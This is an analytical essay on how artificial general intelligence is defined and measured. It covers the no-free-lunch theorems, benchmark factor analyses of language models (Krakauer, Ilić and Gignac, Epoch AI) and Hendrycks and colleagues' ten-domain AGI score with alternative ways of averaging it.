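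They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents ranked as expected. Random choice scored lowest, followed by a program that tracks which action earns the most reward, three increasingly refined learning programs, and a practical approximation of AIXI. With fewer steps, the AIXI approximation lost its advantage because it learned slowly. Small changes to the machine, such as adding symbols to its tape, had little effect on the results.

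This is some evidence that ordinary machines don't behave like Leike and Hutter's contrived ones, though Legg and Veness admit that a single machine is "one data point". Nearly 40 per cent of the valid programs they generated were also at most ten symbols long, and programs that short describe very simple worlds.

In José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which predates the formula, test-takers continue or complete sequences of letters. The test measures each sequence's complexity with a computable alternative to Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for running time. For example, "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. People have taken the test, with plausible results, but it requires only prediction. Legg and Hutter object that someone who succeeds in the real world must be "more than an insightful spectator".

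### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some critics believe that mathematics rules out general intelligence altogether. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state a simple version for classification. Let X be a finite set of items and Y a finite set of labels, and let a problem be any function that gives each item a label. An algorithm sees the correct labels for some of the items and guesses the rest. If every possible function is equally likely, then the expected proportion of wrong guesses on the unseen items is the same for every algorithm:

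(|Y| − 1) / |Y|,

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels the error rate is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin.

For example, with three items and the labels 0 and 1, there are eight possible functions. Suppose the algorithm learns that the first two items both have the label 1. Only two functions fit, 1-1-1 and 1-1-0, and they are equally likely, so the first two labels don't help the algorithm predict the third.

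Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search, in which an algorithm tries points one after another, looking for a high or low value. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the core of it. For any two search algorithms A and B that never try the same point twice,

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B).

Here the sum runs over every function f from one finite set to another, m is the number of points tried, and E(Φ) is the expected performance by any measure based on the values found. An algorithm that moves downhill in search of a low point therefore performs the same, on average across all these functions, as one that moves uphill.

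Goldfeder and colleagues argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, partly by citing the search theorem, which they summarize as saying that no single algorithm works best for every problem. To conclude from this that general intelligence is impossible, one must also assume that a general intelligence has to do well across all possible problems, weighted equally. Hardly anyone defines AGI that way. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives simple environments more weight, as they replied in 2007 when Bruce Edmonds raised the theorem as an objection.

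The theorem doesn't favor specialists either. Averaged over all possible problems, a protein-folding program does no better than a general learner, and neither does better than random guessing. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy will do worse if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks. This argument doesn't follow from the theorem, which places no limit on how much computation an algorithm uses. The argument is also weaker when tasks overlap, because someone who learns arithmetic for one job can use it in the next. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure, but warn that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity and make it worse at each.

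The usual reply to the theorem is that the world is not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the uniform assumption "absurd" for real situations.

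Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this reply on data. Almost no dataset drawn uniformly at random can be compressed, but they could greatly compress the labels in most of the real datasets they tried. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts as images, and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks learned from these tables even though the data has no visual structure, and the researchers could prove that much of this success would carry over to new examples. Language models, even untrained ones, also gave simple sequences of numbers higher probability than complicated ones. So one kind of learner can suit many subjects because the subjects share a kind of simplicity, though these results don't show that it will beat a specialist at any of them.

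Wolpert doesn't think this disposes of the theorem. He never claimed that real problems are uniformly distributed, and he points out that showing they aren't "does not establish" which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well only if its assumptions match the problems it is used on. Averaged over every possible distribution of problems, all search algorithms perform equally well. He says Lattimore and Hutter get their free lunch by assuming that simple problems are more likely. They call their own first result of this kind "extremely weak". But Igel and Toussaint found, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to have the special symmetry that makes all algorithms equal.

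Wolpert is right that no one can prove in advance that the future will resemble the past, a point David Hume made in the eighteenth century. But this applies to all learning from experience, including physics and the training of a protein-folding program, so it is no special obstacle to AGI. The theorem does show that even a general learner needs assumptions that fit its world. Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth, so nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving.

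### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues' other premise, that humans are not general, does not depend on a theorem. One of them, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, had already called human generality "simply an illusion" on a podcast in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said "we suck at" chess because people lack the memory to explore enough of the possible moves.

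Legg and Hutter had made a similar point in 2007. They described the human brain as "quite specialised", since much of it processes information from the senses, and wondered whether a person would score much higher on their measure than some learning programs. In an experiment that Legg and Veness mention, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues put people and a simple learning program into small artificial worlds with random layouts, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that these worlds suited algorithms, which is close to LeCun's point that people do much better in surroundings like the ones they know.

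The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She considers AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". In her view, different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but that flexibility makes them poor at long-term planning.

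Legg and Hutter give a numerical example of a similar conflict. One agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. Another explores for 80 steps, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much time they have. Gopnik is therefore right that no finite mind can be best at everything. But an adult can be reasonably good at both learning and planning, and AGI requires only that combination, at roughly the human level. Test scores can help answer the separate question of whether a single general factor lies behind people's different abilities.

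Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X in December 2025, calling him "just plain incorrect" and distinguishing general from universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he considered a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory). He said that brains and large AI models approximate such machines.

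The distinction between universal and general intelligence is sound, because Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence covers every computable environment and AGI never had to. But Hassabis's test for generality is too easy to pass, because with unlimited time, a program that blindly tried every possible answer could solve any problem whose answers it could check. For this reason, Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had written with Hutter that success in the very long run "might not require much intelligence at all". As Goldfeder and colleagues replied, what matters is how much a system can learn with the time and memory it actually has.

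Hassabis had a better argument, which Goldfeder and colleagues don't answer. He found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. They say that people adapt very well to tasks that mattered in their evolution and cannot reach a high level at many others. But designing jet engines played no part in human evolution, so human abilities clearly extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them, even if a computer plays better chess.

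LeCun has shown that people are not universal and that the best human performance is no natural limit. Hassabis accepts the first point and need not dispute the second, since his company built programs that beat the best human players at Go. He has shown that a mind can be specialised by the standards of mathematics and still be very broad by the standards of work and science. They disagree less about machines than their tone suggests. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune, both said that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence. Their views have since diverged. Later that year, The Decoder reported that Hassabis placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity, a point at which technological change becomes explosively fast, while LeCun still suggested that language models were not intelligent.

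### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues want to replace AGI with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly the system learns new skills. The system would not have to do everything at once, and they expect progress to come from many specialised systems, since a program that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to beat the best specialist at either.

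Part of this is an improvement, because a list of skills to test never ends and a system that has memorised the answers to a benchmark may learn nothing new. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is closest to François Chollet's measure of skill learning. They are less fair to Legg and Hutter, whom they accuse of emphasising ability over adaptability. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so a slow learner loses reward. Legg and Hutter also wrote that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn "as quickly as possible" within the constraints of the problem.

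The proposal is also no narrower than most definitions of AGI. It covers "any task humans can do" and requires the system to exceed humans at all of them, which is harder than matching them. It differs from AGI in dropping the word "general" from the name and in allowing the system to learn each task when it needs to.

Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined, saying that the choice between economic value, social agreement or some other standard is largely separate from their argument. But a measure of learning speed that covers more than one task requires such a standard. Suppose one system learns protein folding in one day and laundry folding in ten, while another takes four days to learn each. If the two tasks count equally, the first system averages 5.5 days and the second averages 4, so the second is faster. If protein folding counts for nine-tenths of the total, the first system's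 average falls to 1.9 days while the second's stays at 4, so the first is faster.

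## Whether AI test scores reveal one underlying capability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single ability, general intelligence or g, which people use in every test. Researchers have since run the same kind of analysis on language models, using benchmarks as the tests. If one ability lay behind all the scores, "general intelligence" would name a real property of these machines. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't establish whether such an ability exists, because it only adds up results.

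In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that language models have a general factor, but that it peaked around the start of 2024 and has weakened since. The evidence for the factor is much better than the evidence for its decline.

### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Four tests make six pairs, and statisticians put the six correlations in a square table called the correlation matrix. The entries on its diagonal are all 1 because every test correlates perfectly with itself.

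Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation among the test-takers. This sum is the first component. Each rescaled test contributes one unit of variation, so four tests contribute four units. If the first component captures three of them, it accounts for 75 per cent of the variation. The number of units a component captures is its eigenvalue.

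The arithmetic is easy when every pair of tests has the same correlation. The best weights are then equal, and the first eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the matrix: one 1 and K − 1 copies of r, where K is the number of tests. The first component's share is therefore

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.90, the first principal component explains (1 + 2.7)/4, or 92.5 per cent, of the variance in scores. At 0.73 it explains about 80 per cent. Even if the tests are unrelated, it explains 25 per cent, because the four components share the variance equally.

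In people, different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). The formula gives about 52 per cent for ten tests that correlate at 0.47. Psychologists usually get a little less because they prefer factor analysis, a related method that excludes variation specific to each test.

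### The rise and fall

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, mostly from the developers' own reports. He says 42 per cent of the resulting table is filled, but his count of 246 scores in 546 cells gives 45 per cent. Scores are missing because developers stop using older tests on new models, and nobody runs the newer tests on models already released.

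Only 19 of the models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks. These cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Across these 19 models, the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, about twice the usual figure for people.

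To see how this changed, Krakauer dropped the science test, which left 22 models with complete scores, and divided them into four periods.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share if all correlations were equal | Share Krakauer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
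| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

He argues that the factor was strongest while every laboratory took the same approach, using bigger networks and more data, and that it weakened once they began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

The first three periods fit the formula almost exactly, but the share in the last is 64 per cent, seven points above the formula's 57. The formula assumes equal correlations. When they are unequal, the first component can put more weight on the tests that correlate most strongly, so for a given average correlation its share can be higher than the formula's value but never lower. Suppose that three tests correlate with each other at 0.86 and the fourth correlates with none of them. The six correlations average 0.43, as in Krakauer's last period, but the first component can put all its weight on the three related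 tests and capture (1 + 2 × 0.86)/4, or 68 per cent. The seven-point gap therefore means that some of the four tests still correlated much more strongly with each other than others did.

Krakauer also gives the second component in that period an eigenvalue of 1.88, which is too large. The eigenvalues for four tests add up to 4, and the first component's 64 per cent share accounts for 2.56, which leaves 1.44 for the other three components together. The calculation probably mixed two ways of computing variance, which inflates the result by a third when there are four models. Without that error the eigenvalue is about 1.41, so the component still counts as a factor under the common rule of thumb that the eigenvalue must be above 1. The same correction lowers the second eigenvalue for the earliest period from 1.24 to 0.83, so that component no longer counts as a factor.

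A more serious problem is that the last period covers only four models. In a test described below, Krakauer shuffled the scores to see how large a first component chance alone could produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64 per cent or more. With four models, this would happen more often. The 64 per cent is therefore compatible with a weakened general factor, no general factor, or a strong one measured on an unusual set of models.

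When Krakauer instead pools the models, adding them in order of release, the first component's share never falls below 90 per cent on the four tests. He argues that the early models, which were bad at everything, dominate the pool and hide the later change. That is fair, and he has a better comparison than the four-model one, with seven models in each period. On all five tests, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third.

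But G may have fallen partly because the leading models were nearing the maximum score on older tests, such as GSM8K, by 2024. Krakauer himself points out that a test on which they all score above 90 per cent is useless for this analysis. If four models score 91, 92, 92 and 93 on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, chance determines much of their order, and the correlation with other tests drops even if a single ability produced all the scores.

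### What remains after subtracting the factor

If the general factor explained all the variation in the scores, removing it should leave only noise. Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five-test scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He reads this as evidence of trade-offs, in which a model improves at one kind of task "at the expense of another", and concludes that the general factor hides specialization among the models.

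Most of that negative correlation comes from the subtraction. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each pupil's average mark from each of their marks. The remainders for each pupil must add up to about zero, so a pupil who scores above their own average in French must score below it in another test. Five sets of remainders that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of −1/4, so Krakauer's −0.24 is what one would expect even without trade-offs.

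After the subtraction, scores in competition mathematics and graduate science are still positively correlated (0.59), as are those in school arithmetic and programming (0.53), while school arithmetic and graduate science are negatively correlated (−0.80). This pattern seems to reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, but it is not very stable. The correlation between mathematics and science was 0.92 within the second period and 0.13 within the third.

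Krakauer's permutation analysis is the best guide to how much of this to believe. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any relation between tests, and kept a component only if it was larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. The first component passed in all seven groupings he tried, including one with only nine models, but no second component passed in any of them. He could not run the test on the last period because four models on four benchmarks provide too little data, and he says a second factor there remains a suggestion.

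Krakauer relies more on what he calls the Great Rotation. Adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the five-test data turns the first component by 6.4 degrees, meaning that the weights on the tests shift. He takes this to show that what it means to be generally intelligent has changed. But directions 6.4 degrees apart are nearly the same (their cosine is 0.994), and leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full sample moves the component by 5.6 degrees, so one unusual model among 19 explains the shift.

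### Larger samples

Ilić and Gignac studied many more models. They took results for 3,862 from a public repository, removed near-copies to leave 591, and compared those on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. They had expected to find four narrower abilities as well, based on the psychology of human intelligence, but that statistical model failed and they found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. Three of the tests (one on ethics and law, one on health and one on miscellaneous facts) correlated with one another at 0.98 or above, so they were nearly the same test. Ilić and Gignac accept that a narrow choice of tests may have inflated the general factor.

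In March 2026, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh reported in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

By contrast, an older study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models of the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks: comprehension (33 per cent of the variation), predicting the next word (31 per cent) and reasoning (17 per cent). It concluded that the abilities of language models "are not monolithic". But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual measures. The factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie them.

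The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a study of 60 models that found eight factors using a more permissive rule than Krakauer's. The choice of tests matters even more. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between one factor and three partly to test batteries that are too narrow for this kind of analysis, and there is good evidence for that. When Krakauer added a sixth benchmark, a harder version of MMLU, the first component's share of the variance dropped to 62 per cent, though only nine models had taken all six tests. Scores on the harder MMLU had almost no correlation with programming scores (0.04).

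*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers a wider range of tasks, including video and computer use. The first component captured only about half the variation in scores. A second, borderline component separated models that are good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name. A result from Haznitrama and colleagues fits the general factor even less well. They gave up to ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, and the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The result is only suggestive with so few models, but psychologists would expect this sort of test to correlate strongly with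 g.

All these studies also include only models with scores on most of the tests, so their samples consist of language models. A general factor among language models is no evidence about AlphaFold or a satnav, which cannot take the tests.

### Why scores might rise together without a common ability

Spearman saw a pattern in test scores and inferred an ability that causes it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the first component of the scores, from psychological g, the ability that is supposed to explain it. Psychometric g is comparable to a consumer price index, which summarises thousands of prices and changes when they do but does not set them.

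The simplest alternative explanation is that models get better at nearly everything over time. Any sample that mixes old and new models will therefore show strong correlations between test scores, just as height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and attributes this partly to such an effect. Some tests in its collection have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank those models in the same order.

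Krakauer checked this by removing the trend. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model fell above or below it. The first component's share dropped from 90 to 77 per cent, and every pair of tests still correlated positively. Zhu did much the same with newer data, using 96 entries from a July 2026 public leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor, and removing its effect cut the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. This was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had announced beforehand, so Zhu reported the prediction as failed. Time therefore explains some of the general factor but far from all of it. Krakauer's results for groups of models released within a few months of each other also support this conclusion, since there is little trend within each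 group.

Model size might also explain why scores on different tests rise together. Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared, and it correlated with the number of parameters in the model. Kearns calls this general factor "illusory", a stand-in for size, because a statistical model that included size divided it into two large factors and a smaller one. But the factor split in almost exactly the same way when Kearns left size out and only rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100 per cent, so including size did not cause the split. When Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about what psychologists find in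 people.

A factor can also be real even if it has a known cause. Cars with bigger engines accelerate faster, climb better and pull heavier loads, and their power is real even though it tracks engine size. Similarly, if making a network larger improves it at everything, that is some reason to believe in a general capability. The same applies to time, as Zhu recognises, because later models contain real progress, and controlling for release date removes that progress too.

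Shared training is harder to rule out. The models learn from overlapping internet text, so two tests may correlate because the same web pages help with both. Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and work to raise those scores. Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, every skill needs separate work, but the scores still rise together because customers want all the skills and developers work on all of them. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

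Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether correlated test scores reveal one underlying ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without any general ability. If the mind consists of many small independent elements and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about half their elements, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would explain 55 per cent of the variance, close to the human figure, though nothing in the mind corresponds to it. If each test drew on nine-tenths of the elements, the correlations would be about 0.9, and the first component of four tests would explain 92.5 per cent, which is Krakauer's peak figure.

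In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another way that abilities could become correlated, which they called mutualism. Abilities that start out unrelated help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, and knowing more mathematics helps the child read harder books. After some years all of the abilities correlate, again without any single ability underlying the rest.

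Thomson's theory is a strong reason not to infer a cause from a correlation matrix alone. It does less to undermine the idea of general capability, at least at the high correlations found in language models. If nearly every task draws on nearly all of the same elements, then those elements together work like a general ability, and an engineer who improves a large share of them will improve performance on almost every task. An experiment could distinguish the theories. One could train a model on a single skill and see which others improve, or write a test that no developer has prepared for and see whether the usual ranking holds. Epoch AI suggests the second, but notes that outsiders do not know what was in the training data and so cannot tell which tests would be new to the models.

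### How well one number predicts

Defenders of the general factor can argue that it predicts test scores, whatever its cause. Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines dozens of benchmarks into one figure for each model, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index value, so a model's results on a few benchmarks can be used to forecast its results on the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that these forecasts are good. If the general factor were only a label for a collection of unrelated skills, a model's results on some benchmarks would not help predict its results on others.

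The same paper accepts that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with an overall score of 155 might perform on mathematics like a model with an overall score of 160. The general index can also give a low score to a specialised model that excels in its field, and too high a score to a model whose developer has tuned it to the tests.

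Zhu measured how much a single score leaves out. Four of the 12 benchmarks in the study imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and long tasks with software tools. The usual rule for counting factors gave just one for the whole set, so these four did not form a separate factor. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, first with one general factor and then with three. Using three factors lowered the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where guessing the average every time would give an error of about 1. Three factors did better with the simpler, linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The general factor therefore leaves out only a little, and a purchaser who knew only a model's general score could still estimate its results on these tests fairly well.

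The gap is wider at the level of individual questions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the answers of more than 4,000 AI models to questions from six benchmarks. They held back some of the answers and tested how often a statistical model gave a right answer a higher probability of being right than a wrong one. With only a general factor, it did so 90 per cent of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95 per cent, but the separate factors alone also reached 95 per cent. Without the general factor, however, the statistical model was worse at reproducing the correlations between benchmarks, which that factor captures.

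### Adding people to the scale

The comparisons so far are between models, but most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, tried to place models and people on Epoch AI's scale and found that no single ordering works. Most people solve abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI almost perfectly, while many models do badly on them. On the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, the best model scores 95 per cent, experts score 81 per cent, and skilled people without the relevant training score 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing among four options. A single scale cannot fit both results, because if it ranks a model above a person for science, it must also do so for puzzles.

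The Lab therefore replaced the single scale with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. The new version was far better at predicting scores left out of the fitting. By the end of August 2026, it placed the leading models above every group of people on science, about level with skilled generalists on agent work, and below experts on puzzles. The choice of four scales is weakly supported. Only 6 per cent of the table's cells contained scores, and repeated runs disagreed about what the scales were until the Lab added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. But the reversal between puzzles and science also appears in the raw scores, which don't depend on these assumptions.

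This makes it harder to equate the general factor with the "general intelligence" in AGI. A single number captures much of the difference between models, but it is a poor way to compare models with people, because models have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A model whose index score rises is getting better at the abilities that separate good language models from bad ones, which may not be the abilities it still lacks compared with a person.

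Krakauer holds that a claim to be approaching AGI "should be a straightforward claim" about correlations, namely that a single component is coming to account for performance on every task. He finds that component shrinking, so he concludes that AI is not heading towards AGI, and he would rather people talked about the dimensions of intelligence. Ilić and Gignac also prefer to define general intelligence by correlations, and they recognise that it can then exist at any level of ability. If every model's scores were halved, the correlations would stay the same, so a population of weak models could have a strong general factor. If every model instead matched a capable adult on every test, there would be no differences left to correlate and the factor would vanish, even though most people would say that AGI had arrived.

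## Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part AGI score

In October 2025 a team of 33 researchers proposed a score that compares an AI system with a person instead of with other systems. *A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The team included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a critic of it. On their scale, where 100 per cent means AGI, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) 57 per cent.

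The adult in the definition is one person, not the combined expertise of every profession, and physical skills don't count. A full score still represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, which many university graduates have not. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer the score as a forecast of job losses or danger, for which they have separate definitions. "Replacement AI" does almost all work better and more cheaply than people, and "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a new pathogen. Either could arrive before or after AGI.

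### Ten domains, ten points each

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges human mental abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as remembering a list at the bottom. Psychologists developed it from a century of factor analysis of test results. Almost all major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

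Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
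| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that doesn't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
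| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |

The published score is the sum of each column. The first three domains, the next four (reasoning and memory) and the last three (the senses and speed) contribute as follows:

GPT-4: 18 + 6 + 3 = 27

GPT-5: 29 + 15 + 13 = 57

The score divides each domain's ten points among narrower skills. In auditory processing, for example, GPT-5 got all four points for transcribing speech, two of the three for speaking naturally, and none of the three for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm and judging music, for a total of six.

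Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of setting a fixed exam, and anyone can test a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't reach 100 per cent by training a model on the answers to one dataset, and testers can reword questions to catch a model that has memorised them. But two graders may arrive at different scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also criticise earlier schemes, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The 100 per cent mark rests largely on a judgement about what a proficient adult can do.

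The scores are also out of date. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 per cent score is for a model from August 2025, not the best systems of late 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to score higher when run as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 per cent in every domain. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that ordinary research and engineering would close most of the gap. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

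### The zero for memory

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points in the other seven domains. This jagged profile is lowest in long-term memory storage, where both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero.

The storage tests check whether an AI system can recall details from earlier sessions, such as the ending of a draft novel the user shared yesterday or a formatting rule the user set earlier in the week. Using a language model doesn't normally change its network, so whatever a user tells it is lost when the conversation ends unless another program saves it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

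Developers work around a model's lack of long-term memory by feeding it very long texts, such as all the code in a project, or by giving it a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". Long texts take a lot of computation to process, and the method fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. The researchers would prefer a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

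It isn't obvious that a workaround should score zero, though. One test asks the system to repeat a shopping list from an earlier session, and a chatbot that saved notes and searched them would pass. Burnell and colleagues would grade what a system achieves, regardless of method, and would count its built-in tools as part of the system. But they concede that looking up historical events on the internet doesn't demonstrate a memory for history. Notes are a good substitute for remembering addresses but a poor one for practising a skill such as surgery. If graders give credit for notes, scores for memory could rise much faster than the ability to learn from experience.

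### Adding or multiplying

Because the published score is a sum, strength in one domain makes up for failure in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would score 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a total could mislead, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to change the arithmetic. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain percentages together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-4, GPT-5 and the imaginary 90 per cent system would all score nothing. Both kinds of average belong to one family:

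M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of p give still more weight to the weakest domains, until only the lowest score matters. Fourati's own measure is the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. These are the values Fourati reports, using an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5:

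| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| p = −1 | 0 | 0 |
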